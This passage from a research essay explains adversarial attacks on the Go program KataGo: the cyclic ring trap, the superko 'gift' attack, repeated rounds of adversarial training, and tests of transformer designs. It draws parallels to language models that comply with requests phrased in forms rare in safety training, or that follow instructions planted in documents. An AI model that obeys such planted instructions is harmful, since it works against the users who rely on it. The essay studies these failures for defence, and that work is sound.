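Both accounts are general enough to apply outside vision, but direct tests in language models are scarce. The closest is *Signal in the Noise* (2025), which examines polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. Suppressing or amplifying a neuron changed a model's behaviour by an amount that correlated with how polysemantic the neuron was. Weaknesses found in two small models also carried over to larger ones, including Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, through changes to the text alone.

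This is consistent with the superposition account but does not confirm it. Neurons can be polysemantic even when features do not overlap, because the features' directions may not line up with individual neurons. A large effect from changing a neuron also does not show that ordinary text attacks exploit interference.

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) tests the related geometric idea that attacks succeed because a model has many more input dimensions than output dimensions. An attacker able to directly set the internal activity for one token could dictate up to about 100 of the tokens that followed. The ratio of input control to output influence stayed about the same across model sizes, so larger models gained no obvious protection. But someone who plants an instruction in an email controls only the words, not the model's internal activity. The experiment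 also did not measure feature overlap.

Salvatore and colleagues leave language to future work. They suspect that exponentially many strings of gibberish would lead a model to predict any given next token. Such strings would be the equivalent of noise that a classifier labels as a cat. Even if they are right, this would explain nonsense suffixes better than prompt injections in plain language.

### Why a trap in Go is different

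None of these experiments on superposition or perceptual manifolds involved KataGo or any other game-playing program. Stevinson and colleagues cite earlier work that found directions inside a network that represent the state of a board game, so the idea of features as directions may well apply to games. The earlier work does not establish whether overlap between those directions causes a program to lose.

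A Go attack also looks very different from the attacks these accounts describe. In the three-class example, the attacker changes every input slightly and all at once, in proportions set by the dot products. A Go player can only place whole stones, and has to build the cyclic trap over many moves while KataGo replies to each one.

These moves also change the correct answer, and KataGo misses the change through many positions in a row. Interference that depended on a precise arrangement of stones would probably disappear after a few more moves, and KataGo's search would have a good chance of finding the correction.

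Pelrine's unaided wins with the cyclic attack also suggest that it exploits a consistent mistake about a type of shape. The positions differed from one game to the next, and a person can carry out the attack from a general description. Finding a good perturbation of a picture, by contrast, normally takes access to a network's gradients or many trial inputs.

Superposition could still produce a consistent mistake. If KataGo's network had a feature for rings that overlapped with its feature for safe groups, the network would rate every ring as safer than it was. The over-broad category account also applies loosely, since the positions that KataGo rates as won with high confidence include many with doomed rings. But that only redescribes the failure, and the method for measuring a category's dimension would not carry over easily, because most boards found by adjusting random noise could never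 arise in a game. To test the superposition explanation, researchers would need to find the two features, measure their overlap, and check whether removing it makes KataGo defend its rings.

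## Too few adversarial situations in training

Whatever features KataGo's network uses, self-play did little to train it to judge rings correctly. According to the sparse coverage explanation, this is because dangerous rings rarely came up.

### What a rare mistake costs

If KataGo misjudges one type of position, which comes up in a share *p* of its self-play games, correcting the error without changing its play elsewhere can raise its win rate by at most *p*. The correction can only change the results of games in which that type of position comes up.

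An attacker does not have to wait for the position to come up. If the attacker can steer a share *q* of games into it and wins a share *w* of those, then

attacker's win rate ≥ *q* · *w*

This doesn't depend on *p*. Correcting a mistake can bring almost no benefit in self-play even if an opponent who knows about the mistake wins nearly every game.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, suggested that the network evaluates a group by something like following it in every direction and adding up liberties until the group ends. A ring has no end, so the network would count the same liberties two or three times and evaluate a doomed ring as safe. Nobody has found this rule inside the network, but unlike the corner count for false eyes, it would produce the error that KataGo makes. Wu roughly estimates that the rule works on more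 than 99.9% of the data in natural games.

If dangerous rings come up in 0.1% of self-play games, correcting the mistake adds at most 0.1 percentage points to KataGo's win rate in self-play. The original cyclic adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The mistake therefore adds about 970 times as much to the attacker's win rate as correcting it adds to KataGo's in self-play.

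A gain of 0.1 percentage points in win rate is worth only about 0.7 points on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. According to KataGo's training site, doubling a network's speed is worth an estimated 150 to 250 Elo points. If handling rings correctly made the network even 0.3% slower, KataGo would probably be no stronger in ordinary games.

Even this overstates how much training pushes the network to correct the mistake. Wu notes that when the counting rule fails in theory, the group is often alive anyway. In self-play, both sides also have the same blind spot, so the opponent may never try to capture a vulnerable ring, and the game then ends without exposing the mistake.

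Rare positions can still appear many times in training. KataGo's current training run had produced over 93 million games by 2026, and 0.1% of that is about 93,000. The coverage explanation therefore has to be that rings were too small a share of training to matter and that the network learned little from each one, not that rings were absent.

### Why good games are not enough

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, proved a related result about learning an equilibrium from a fixed collection of games. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by switching alone. In games like Go, nobody can exploit a player who follows either strategy.

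Cui and Du showed that to learn an equilibrium between two opponents, the training data must cover every one-sided deviation, meaning everything that can happen when one player keeps to the equilibrium and the other does anything. When there is only one decision-maker, data that cover the best strategy are enough to learn it.

Their proof uses two tiny games, A and B. The players choose at the same time, and the table shows how much the row player wins from the column player.

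| | Column plays *b*₁ | Column plays *b*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays *a*₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Row plays *a*₂ | 0 in game A, 1 in game B | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is *a*₁ against *b*₁ in game A, and *a*₂ against *b*₂ in game B. Suppose the data include both equilibria and lack only one deviation, *a*₂ against *b*₁. The two games then look identical in the data, so the learner cannot tell which one it is playing, however much of this data it has. Whatever pair of strategies it chooses, the players could gain a total of 0.25 or more by deviating in at least one of the games.

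The result also holds for games in which players take turns, as in Go. Cui and Du proved that covering all the deviations is sufficient as well as necessary. The error of their learning method shrinks in proportion to

√(*C* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of games in the data. *C* is the largest ratio between how often a deviation reaches some situation and how often the data do. If an attacker reaches a situation in 97% of games and the data contain it in 0.1%, the ratio is 970. The learner would need 970 times as many games to get the same guarantee as from data that visited the situation as often as the attacker does.

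Self-play mostly produces games between two strong players, whereas the cyclic adversary is an extreme one-sided deviation that plays too badly to beat amateurs. The theorem therefore shows how a program could learn from an enormous number of good games and still be exploitable, but it doesn't show that this happened to KataGo. Cui and Du's learner has fixed data, doesn't know the rules in advance and treats every situation separately. KataGo keeps generating games, can work out the consequences of a move by search, and has a network that generalises between positions, so in principle it could have learned about rings from much less data than the theorem requires.

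### Why resisting attacks can take more examples

The training data may contain the right kinds of situation but too few of them. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a robust classifier can need far more training examples than an ordinary one.

In the paper's main model, each picture consists of *d* numbers. The two classes have centres *θ* and −*θ*, whose coordinates are typically about 1 in size, and each number includes random noise with a standard deviation of roughly *d*^(1/4). One labelled picture is enough to learn a classifier with 99% accuracy. If an attacker can change each number by up to ε, every learning algorithm needs roughly ε²√*d* pictures, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

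A simple classifier shows where the formula comes from. It averages *n* training pictures, after reversing the signs of those from the second class, to get a list of weights *w*. It then labels a new picture *x* by the sign of *w* · *x*. The real difference between the classes contributes about *d* to this total. Each weight also contains leftover noise of about σ/√*n*. On an ordinary picture, the effects of this noise mostly cancel out. But an attacker can change every number in the direction that its weight makes most harmful, and all *d* effects then add up. The classifier resists the attack only if

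ε · *d* · σ/√*n* < *d*, which means *n* > ε²σ² ≈ ε²√*d*

The classifier can therefore be accurate long before its weights are free enough of noise for it to be robust. CIFAR-10 images contain 3,072 numbers each, so √*d* is about 55.

Schmidt and colleagues saw a similar gap in practice. An adversarially trained network learned to classify almost all of its CIFAR-10 training pictures correctly under attack, but it got only 47% of test pictures right under attack, compared with about 87% without one. Bartoldson and colleagues later got much better results by training on huge numbers of artificial pictures, as one would expect if a shortage of examples was part of the problem.

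Robustness sometimes requires no extra data. When every pixel is either black or white, a classifier that first rounds each pixel to the nearer of the two needs no more data than an ordinary classifier, because rounding removes small changes. A linear classifier, which cannot round, still needs far more. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that how much data robustness requires depends on both the kind of data and the kind of classifier, so a learner that generalises in the right way may need few extra examples.

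The theorem is about small changes to ordinary images, so it supports the coverage explanation more directly in vision than in Go. For Go, the best evidence comes from adding the missing positions to training.

### Adding rings to KataGo's training

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. They later added positions with other rings that Go players had found online, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues call this positional adversarial training.

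Adversarial training worked well against the original attack. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attackers' project site, the May 2023 network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games without using search. The 2022 network had lost every game under the same conditions.

The attackers then continued training their adversary against the repaired networks. The table shows the results, along with those of a new attack that does not use rings. Each compute figure includes the training of the earlier adversary that the new one started from.

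| KataGo network | Adversary | Adversary's training compute, as a share of KataGo's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | 47% at 4,096 visits, 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | "Continuous" cyclic | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
| May 2024 | "Big" cyclic | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |

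In February 2024, between the last two networks in the table, Wu added positions from the continuous and gift attacks to KataGo's training. The continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. The gift adversary had won 91% of games at 512 visits, and afterwards it won none of 200.

But Tseng and colleagues needed only 293 more GPU-days to turn the adversary from May 2023 into the big adversary, which makes KataGo form a larger, oblong ring. The big adversary also beat the December 2023 network, and at 65,536 visits it won more often than the continuous adversary, which had trained against that network. KataGo therefore already misjudged these larger rings before the repair, and training on other rings had not fixed that.

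A person can use the new attacks too. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project site, describes how Pelrine beat the December 2023 network with both ring attacks. Pelrine failed more than 20 times before winning with the continuous attack at 512 visits, but only twice before winning with the big attack at 4,096 visits.

Adversarial training made KataGo harder to beat, since no retrained ring attack matched the original attack's win rate at 4,096 visits. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, and the KataGo project has since released larger and stronger ones, so current win rates may differ.

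### The gift attack

The gift attack exploits superko, the rule against recreating an earlier position, and is important because it does not involve rings.

In an example position, three points lie in a row. The adversary's stones enclose the inner end, KataGo's stones are next to the outer end, and KataGo has one stone on the middle point.

1. KataGo plays on the inner end. It now has two connected stones whose only liberty is the outer end. These are the gift.
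2. The adversary plays on the outer end and captures both stones.
3. KataGo could normally play on the middle point again and capture the adversary's stone. But the board would then look exactly as it did before step 1, so superko forbids the move.
4. The adversary uses its next turn to make the pocket into an eye.

If the adversary's group already has another eye, it is now permanently safe when it should have died. KataGo could have prevented this by playing on the outer end itself, which would have connected its stone to the others. Tseng and colleagues point out that the gift would gain KataGo nothing even without superko.

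By move 24 of one game on the project site, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98%. At move 206 it starts offering pairs of stones, which is harmless at first. The adversary then forms an eye at the top of the board, and KataGo offers two more stones there at move 344. The adversary captures them, KataGo cannot recapture, and the group at the top survives. KataGo still appears to be ahead, but at move 366 it makes the same mistake on the left side and loses the lead.

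KataGo trained with the superko rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko currently forbids. But when KataGo offers the gift, the forbidden recapture is still two moves away, so the input does not mark it yet. A plausible explanation is that superko hardly ever changes the result when this shape appears in self-play, so the network learned to ignore it. If so, the gift attack is a second example of a mistake that matters little in ordinary games but a great deal against an attacker.

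After Tseng and colleagues reported the attack, Wu checked older KataGo networks and found that they misjudged the same positions, so training on rings had not caused the problem. Search corrects this mistake much more easily than the mistake about rings. Pelrine made the attack work when KataGo examined only one position per move (one visit), but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits.

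### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers may have needed more attacks and a larger share of adversarial games in training. Tseng and colleagues tested this with iterated adversarial training, starting from the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary.

In each of nine rounds, they first trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary. KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself, to keep its general strength. When its results stopped improving, they froze KataGo and trained the adversary to beat it.

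In each round of training, KataGo with 256 visits soon won more than 95% of its games against the current adversary, though it rarely reached 100%. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, whose games stayed in its training data, so forgetting does not explain why the next attack succeeded.

Tseng and colleagues tested the final network against its last adversary and two others that had never played the intermediate versions.

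| Adversary | Training compute, as a share of the final network's | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round adversary | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| "Atari" | 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| "Stalling" | 9% | 91% at 512 visits, 5% at 4,096 |

All three still win by capturing rings. The atari adversary leaves many of its stones in atari, where KataGo could capture them on its next move. In a game that *Iterated adversarial training* describes, the adversary threatens to split the ring at its weak links. KataGo connects the links instead of capturing any of the stones in atari, which uses up the ring's last liberties. The stalling adversary passes for its first few moves, for unclear reasons, and then builds a fairly conventional trap.

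The defence helped against the atari and stalling attacks, which almost stopped working at 4,096 visits and did not recover with more training. But the ninth-round adversary still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits, about a thousand times the threshold for superhuman play. KataGo also became somewhat weaker at ordinary Go. The undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final defended network when both used 4,096 visits.

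Over the nine rounds, training the defences took 282 GPU-days and training the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, KataGo learned to resist the latest attack in 8 GPU-days, and finding the next attack took 1,195. Tseng and colleagues think a better training schedule could have saved about 420 of those, so the ratio partly reflects their method.

The 18-to-1 ratio mainly shows that resisting a known attack takes much less compute than finding a new one, so it doesn't establish that the defender has the advantage. A developer who wants to train against future attacks has to find them first, and an outside attacker needs only one that the developer missed. The atari adversary took 1,401 GPU-days in total, much less than the nine rounds that were supposed to prevent attacks like it.

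### Why the repairs do not spread

These experiments support part of the coverage explanation. Adding a tiny share of games from the attacks eliminated most losses to those same attacks. The extra examples should have done little if KataGo's network were simply unable to represent rings. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong.

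But coverage alone does not explain why the network needed so many examples. The attacks vary in the size and location of the ring and in the shape of the adversary's group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a person, because capturing the inside group in time works against every attack. KataGo learned to defend against one variant after another without learning this general principle.

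Wu's explanation is that a race to capture can involve too many combinations of factors. The outcome can depend on how many liberties each group has, whether the groups share them, how large their eyes are, and whether three or four groups are fighting at once. It can also depend on a ko, a shape in which the players could recapture single stones forever if the rules allowed it.

If eight such factors matter and each can take three values, there would be 3⁸, or 6,561, kinds of ring, not counting differences in size or position on the board. At a recent rate of about 314,000 training games a week, starting 0.3% of them from rings would give about 940 ring games a week. KataGo would then need about seven weeks to play each kind once.

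Ordinary races to capture vary just as much, and KataGo handles them well because self-play produces them constantly. What it has learned about ordinary groups does not carry over properly to rings, and what it learns about one ring carries over only partly to the next. Rings in 0.08% of games would be more than enough if the network could learn about every ring from one example, but even 18% might not be enough if it learned only about nearly identical rings.

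Some evidence suggests that KataGo was learning more than individual cases. When Wu first added rings to its training, the network needed several hundred million training steps before the original adversary's win rate fell sharply. The continuous adversary's win rate fell faster after its positions were added. The earlier training may have made the later repair easier, although the two attacks and networks also differed in other ways.

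Sparse coverage therefore explains why self-play left the mistake in place, but poor generalisation is also needed to explain why the mistake keeps returning. Tseng and colleagues suggest working on both, by finding more efficient ways to generate varied attacks and by getting networks to learn more from each one. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of the same player. Training against varied opponents would be a good test of the coverage explanation, because it might produce rings without anyone having to know about them in advance.

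### Unusual text

The steering argument also applies to language models. Attacking them is easier because the attacker can often type the unusual text directly, whereas a Go player has to build a trap over many moves while KataGo replies.

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests by showing them examples, but the examples cannot cover every phrasing, language, code or file format someone might use. A model that has learned to refuse a request in ordinary English could still comply when the same request comes in a form that was rare in safety training. As in Go, this weakness would barely affect the model's average performance if people rarely wrote that way.

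How often this happens depends on how well safety training generalises. Howe and colleagues found that training models against hostile strings at the end of a text did not reliably protect them against strings at the beginning, which is the closest parallel to the repairs to KataGo. Larger models were more robust to strings in some other positions, which is more encouraging than the results in Go.

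### When extra reasoning helps

Poor coverage may also limit how much a model gains from extra reasoning. In tests by Zaremba and colleagues, longer reasoning gave much less protection against altered images than against text attacks. One set of altered images fooled OpenAI's o1 model 46% of the time, and still fooled it 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning tested.

*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which predicts that extra run-time compute improves robustness more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. A model can reason about an instruction to ignore an attack only if it still understands the attacked input well enough to follow instructions about it.

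One experiment compared three related models that answer questions about pictures. One had no adversarial training, one was trained lightly against changes of up to 2/255 per colour value, and one was trained heavily against changes of up to 8/255. The attacker adjusted a picture step by step to make the model give a wrong answer, such as calling a round football a cube. The defence was a written reminder that described the object correctly and told the model to trust the text over the picture. Repeating the description five times was a crude way to use more compute.

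The table shows the average number of steps the attacker needed, without the reminder and then with the description repeated five times.

| Adversarial training | Changes of up to 16/255 | Changes of up to 64/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 → 7.0 | 6.2 → 7.4 |
| Light | 18.8 → 27.2 | 6.7 → 9.2 |
| Heavy | No success in 100 steps | 25.4 → 63.2 |

The heavily trained model gained by far the most under the larger attack, as RICH predicts. McDonald and colleagues also emphasise that the lightly trained model gained more under the smaller attack, which was closer to its training. The number of steps rose by 8.4, compared with 2.5 under the larger attack, but the proportional gains were similar, at about 45% and 37%, so this comparison supports the hypothesis less strongly.

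In another test, the models classified 200 attacked pictures, first directly and then after reasoning step by step. Reasoning raised accuracy from 38.0% to 44.5% without adversarial training, from 56.0% to 65.5% with light adversarial training, and from 62.0% to 73.0% with heavy adversarial training. Only the last two gains were statistically significant by the team's test. But with 200 pictures, the gains of 6.5 points without adversarial training and 9.5 points with light training are too close to show that light training made reasoning more useful.

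Larger models didn't do better. On a harder version of the task, reasoning raised accuracy by half a percentage point in a 90-billion-parameter model and by five points in a 72-billion-parameter model, and neither gain was significant. A 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gained substantially from longer reasoning only after McDonald and colleagues adversarially trained the part that processes images. This is better evidence because it compares two versions of the same model.

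A rough check of the same idea using KataGo's search gives mixed results. After nine rounds of adversarial training, increasing search from 512 to 4,096 visits cut the atari adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%. Search had never helped the undefended network nearly that much against the original attack. But the strongest new attacks do not fit this pattern. Ten times as much search roughly halved both the original adversary's odds of beating the undefended network and the big adversary's odds of beating the May 2024 network. More than a year of training on rings had not made search noticeably more effective against that attack.

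For language models, RICH suggests that reasoning should help more against attacks in plain language than against gibberish, because models have seen far more plain language in training. This fits Zaremba and colleagues' better results with text, but McDonald and colleagues' own tests used images. An instruction planted in an email is also only partly familiar, since its words are ordinary but the model may have seen few examples in which it should read a clear instruction without following it.

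## Architecture as the cause

KataGo learns surprisingly little about one ring from training on another. David Wu, its developer, thinks the reason is partly architectural. KataGo's network is convolutional, and the easiest way for such a network to judge a large group may fail when the group forms a ring. If convolution is the problem, a program with a different kind of network should defend its rings properly, and we could infer little from KataGo's losses about systems that don't use convolution.

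### Counting liberties by passing messages

A convolutional network stores a list of numbers for each point on the board. In each layer, a 3-by-3 convolution updates a point's numbers using only that point and its eight neighbours. Information therefore travels one point per layer, and a stone in one corner can affect the opposite corner only after many layers. Each layer has its own weights, so the network has to learn to pass information along in every layer instead of learning to do it once and repeating it.

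Wu suggests that the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. The message from a stone to its neighbour is the number of liberties the stone touches plus the totals arriving from its other neighbours.

A line of four stones, A, B, C and D, has four liberties if each stone has one that no other stone touches. A sends 1 to B, B adds its own liberty and sends 2 to C, and C does the same and sends 3 to D. D adds its own liberty to get the correct total of 4. Totals also travel the other way, so B receives 1 from A and 2 from C, and adding its own liberty also gives 4. The method works for groups with branches too, because only one path leads along the stones from any liberty to any given stone, so no liberty is counted twice.

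Now suppose the stones form a ring, in which four stones touch one liberty each and the rest touch none. The total travelling clockwise rises by one at each of the four stones, so it is 4 after one lap. The message doesn't record where those liberties came from, so each lap adds them again, and the total is 8 after two laps and 12 after three. The anticlockwise total grows in the same way, so a ring that is about to run out of liberties would look very safe.

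The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks. With two convolutions in each block, information could travel about 80 steps, enough to go around a ring of 20 stones four times. The network also pools information from the whole board, but this summary doesn't show which stones are connected.

To count correctly, the network would have to record where each total started or which liberties it already includes. That would be harder to learn and would use more of the network's capacity, and Wu thinks large rings are too rare in self-play to make it worthwhile. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such rings are extremely common.

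### Breaking the ring

Wu's main evidence comes from editing positions that KataGo misjudges. Breaking the ring consistently removes the error, even when the group inside remains surrounded. The error also appears whether the ring's liberties lie outside it or between it and the inner group. This suggests that the ring itself causes the error, rather than the surrounded group.

Wu also gave test positions to three other convolutional programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all badly misjudged the rings. Wu was more than 70% confident that convolution and scarce data together were the main reason for the weakness, even if the details of the counting explanation were wrong. But Wu had no idea whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, would do better.

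Some of Wang and colleagues' findings complicate the counting explanation. KataGo's input already includes liberty counts computed by ordinary code, so the network shouldn't need to pass messages to count a group's current liberties. Any double counting would have to affect something harder, such as how many liberties the group could gain in a fight.

KataGo also sometimes misjudges a ring with one stone missing, although the gap should stop the messages from going all the way around. Perhaps the network treats stones on either side of a small gap as connected because players can often connect them.

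Partway through its training, the cyclic adversary mostly captured large groups that were not rings. It did this by leaving many of its own stones open to capture around a group with few liberties, and KataGo misjudged the group as safe. Wang and colleagues found that this version won consistently when KataGo played without search, but almost never when KataGo used 4,096 visits. KataGo's network therefore seems to have a broader difficulty with large groups, and search may correct it least when the groups form rings.

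### Looking inside KataGo's network

Wang and colleagues looked for the error by comparing the network's internal activity on pairs of almost identical positions. In one pair, from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone breaks the ring. The change alters the score by at most one point and does not affect who is winning, which groups survive, how many liberties they have or what the best next move is. But many versions of KataGo evaluate the two positions very differently.

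Each layer in the comparison has 256 channels, and each channel is a 19-by-19 map of the board. At layer 25, the two positions produced fairly similar activity. At layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly between the positions across the entire board.

The same channels stood out in a pair of positions that the researchers built by hand and, more faintly, in a pair where the ring was safe. As a control, the researchers took a position where the ring already had a gap and made a change that left the gap open, and the channels showed nothing unusual.

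Training on rings also changed these channels. When the researchers compared the attacked network with a later one that had trained on rings, the differences at layer 26 were again concentrated in them. The researchers also compared nine versions of KataGo from before and after this training began. The two versions that had trained on rings were similar to the others up to about layer 11. After that they differed more, with a sharp increase around layer 21.

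These results link the channels to the failure but do not show that the channels cause it. The networks start to differ well before layer 26, and Wang and colleagues caution that the channels may not be the root of the problem. A difference across the whole board could reflect the network's estimate of who is winning, which changes when the ring breaks. The sign of the channels' activity depended on whose turn it was, as expected of such an estimate.

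A stronger test would alter these channels while KataGo evaluates a ring and check whether it then defends the ring. Even if it did, this wouldn't confirm the counting explanation, because any method that fails on rings could produce the same result. Nor would it show that convolution causes the failure, since a different kind of network might learn the same faulty method.

### A Go program with a transformer

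Tseng and colleagues tested the role of convolution by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which divides the board into patches of 2 by 2 points. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each patch draw information directly from any other, so information can cross the board without being relayed between neighbours.

The team replaced only KataGo's backbone, the main body of the network, with a transformer. They kept its inputs, output layers and tree search, and closely followed its self-play training. They trained networks of 4, 8 and 16 layers, starting each larger network on games the smaller ones had played. All the games came from transformers, so the networks could not have learned the weakness by imitating a convolutional network.

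The final network has about 29 million parameters. Training it would have taken about 563 GPU-days with an efficient setup, less than 3% of the compute used to train the 2022 KataGo network.

The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and needed far more search to play well. KataGo is superhuman at 64 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the transformer falls just short of the best human rating at 32,768 visits and passes it at 65,536.

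The team also paid two professionals to play it at 65,536 visits. It beat Yilun Yang by 12 points, lost to Ryan Li, and then beat Li by 4 points in a rematch, according to *Vision transformer*, a page on the attackers' project site.

The transformer lost to Li, who played the "flying dagger", a very complicated corner opening that early versions of KataGo also handled badly. KataGo's developers fixed that weakness by adding positions from the opening to its training. The transformer had not trained on those positions and developed a similar weakness, so self-play left this gap, too, in both kinds of network. Li agreed to avoid the opening in the rematch.

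### Rings still beat it

Without further training, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, close to its results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The rate is low, but this adversary loses to amateurs, so it is very unlikely to have won any of those games by playing well.

Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary against the transformer for another 409 GPU-days. The adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, where the transformer is probably superhuman. The new attack tends to fill the board and use a small group inside the ring.

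*Vision transformer* describes a game in which the adversary claims the centre at move 17 and the transformer completes a ring around it at move 248. At move 255 the transformer captures the group inside, which should have made the ring safe. But the adversary plays back into the empty space and forms a new group, and by move 283 the transformer can no longer save the ring.

Without computer help, Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits. The attack on the transformer was the easiest of those Pelrine reproduced in this study.

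Sixteen layers may be too few to analyse a large ring, so the team also tried smaller boards, where rings are shorter. The adversary still beat the transformer on 13-by-13 boards.

Tseng and colleagues also built an 11-by-11 position that Black should win. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which is about right. Wu found the same pattern in KataGo. More search helped even with the ring intact, lowering White's estimated chance to 6.5% at 2,048 visits. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

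Including the original adversary's training, the attack on the transformer took about 2,600 GPU-days, more than four times the compute used to train the transformer, so the result does not show that transformers can be exploited with little compute. A better-trained transformer might also be harder to beat, though the weakness appeared early in training and showed no sign of shrinking as the program improved.

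As a control, Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network by the same method. The adversary trained against the transformer beat this network very often too, so its attack was not specific to transformers. The convolutional network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformers did, which the team takes as a hint that transformers may be slightly more robust to rings at a given strength.

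The experiment shows that the failure can occur without convolution, so replacing convolution is not enough to fix it. Wu's counting explanation could still be partly right, because attention lets a network use information from the whole board but doesn't require it to. A transformer could learn to pass totals between neighbouring patches if that worked in nearly every game.

### A hybrid that loses less often

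A mixture of the two designs did better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues (2024) tested ResTNet, which alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. They reasoned that convolution is good at local fights and attention is good at patterns that span the board.

The first comparison of designs used a 9-by-9 board, where training takes little compute. Against a set of KataGo networks, a purely convolutional network won 54.6% of games and a pure transformer won 39.9%. The best hybrid, which repeated two convolutional blocks followed by one transformer block, won 60.8%.

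For the full-sized board, they trained a hybrid and a convolutional network, each with ten blocks, on a million games between strong human players. They tested both networks on rings and ladders. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and the outcome can depend on a stone on the far side.

| | Convolutional network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against four KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |
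| Mean squared error in judging rings | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Share of games lost to the cyclic adversary | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |

The second row shows the squared error in predicting who will own each point at the end of the game, from −1 for White to 1 for Black. A confident wrong answer has an error of 4, and an undecided answer of 0 has an error of 1. The hybrid's error of 1.07 is therefore no better than it would get by being undecided every time. But the hybrid could also have reached 1.07 by being confidently right about three-quarters of the time and confidently wrong the rest, which would fit its results against the adversary better.

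The improvement on ladders supports the idea that convolutional networks struggle with long-range patterns. The hybrid also lost to the adversary much less often, but its test was much easier than the pure transformer's. Ju and colleagues started the games from 24 openings that already contained rings and used the existing adversary, which had trained against KataGo. Nobody trained a new adversary against the hybrid. KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary after some training on rings, but then lost to retrained ones.

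The networks also learned from human games instead of self-play, so the experiment can't show what a hybrid would learn by playing itself. It does suggest that architecture affects how severe the weakness is, even though changing the architecture has not removed it.

### KataGo's own transformers

KataGo has now moved to transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells computer analysis of Go games, reports that the new networks give much stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer misreads in complicated fights. It gives no results for rings, and there seems to be no published test of the new networks against the cyclic attack.

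Such a test could be more informative than the earlier experiments. KataGo's main training run has shared its games among networks of different designs, and those games include rings. If the new transformers learned from the same games as recent convolutional networks, researchers could compare the two designs at high strength. They would need to train a new adversary against each, because an attack made for one network might do badly against the other for reasons unrelated to robustness.

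Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison of three convolutional networks with 18, 40 and 60 blocks. All three became more resistant to the original adversary at about the same rate as they trained on more games. The amount of relevant training seems to have mattered much more than depth.

### Convolution and attention in vision

Convolution is a plausible cause in vision as well. A convolutional network builds its representation of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels, so it might rely on fine texture, which an attacker can change without altering the shapes people notice. A transformer can compare distant parts of the image from the first layer, so it might rely less on texture.

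However, transformers are also easy to fool, as Stevinson and colleagues showed by attacking one. Adversarial examples in vision therefore don't require convolution, and neither does the loss of ring-shaped groups of stones in Go.

It is unclear whether transformers are somewhat more robust than convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues cite several studies in which transformers resist small perturbations and unusual images modestly better, and several others that dispute this.

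Convolutional networks and transformers are usually trained with different methods, which makes it hard to tell whether a difference in robustness comes from the architecture. Bai and colleagues tried to separate the effects of architecture and training in *Are Transformers More Robust than CNNs?* (2021). Convolutional networks trained with the methods normally used for transformers resisted adversarial perturbations about as well as transformers did. The transformers kept an advantage on unusual images that nobody had optimised to fool them, and this advantage seemed to come from the architecture.

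Which architecture is more robust can also depend on the attack. *Patch-Fool* (Fu et al., 2022) lets the attacker change a few patches of an image heavily instead of changing every pixel slightly. Transformers could be more vulnerable than convolutional networks to this attack, which is plausible because attention lets one corrupted patch directly influence all the others.

Changing the architecture seems to improve robustness much less than adversarial training does, if at all. Li and colleagues' results on transfer also suggest that how a network learns matters more than its architecture.

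### One stream for instructions and data

Nearly all language models are transformers, so convolution can't explain why they follow planted instructions. David C points to another possible architectural cause, which is that these models receive instructions and data in a single stream of tokens with no built-in boundary between them.

Developers use special tokens to mark where a user's request ends and a retrieved document begins. But these markers are part of the same stream as the text they separate, and the model processes the tokens on both sides with the same weights. It has to learn from examples that a command in a document is not a command from the user.

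If the missing boundary causes prompt injection, adding a boundary should reduce it. Researchers have tried several ways to add one, from better markers to separate models.

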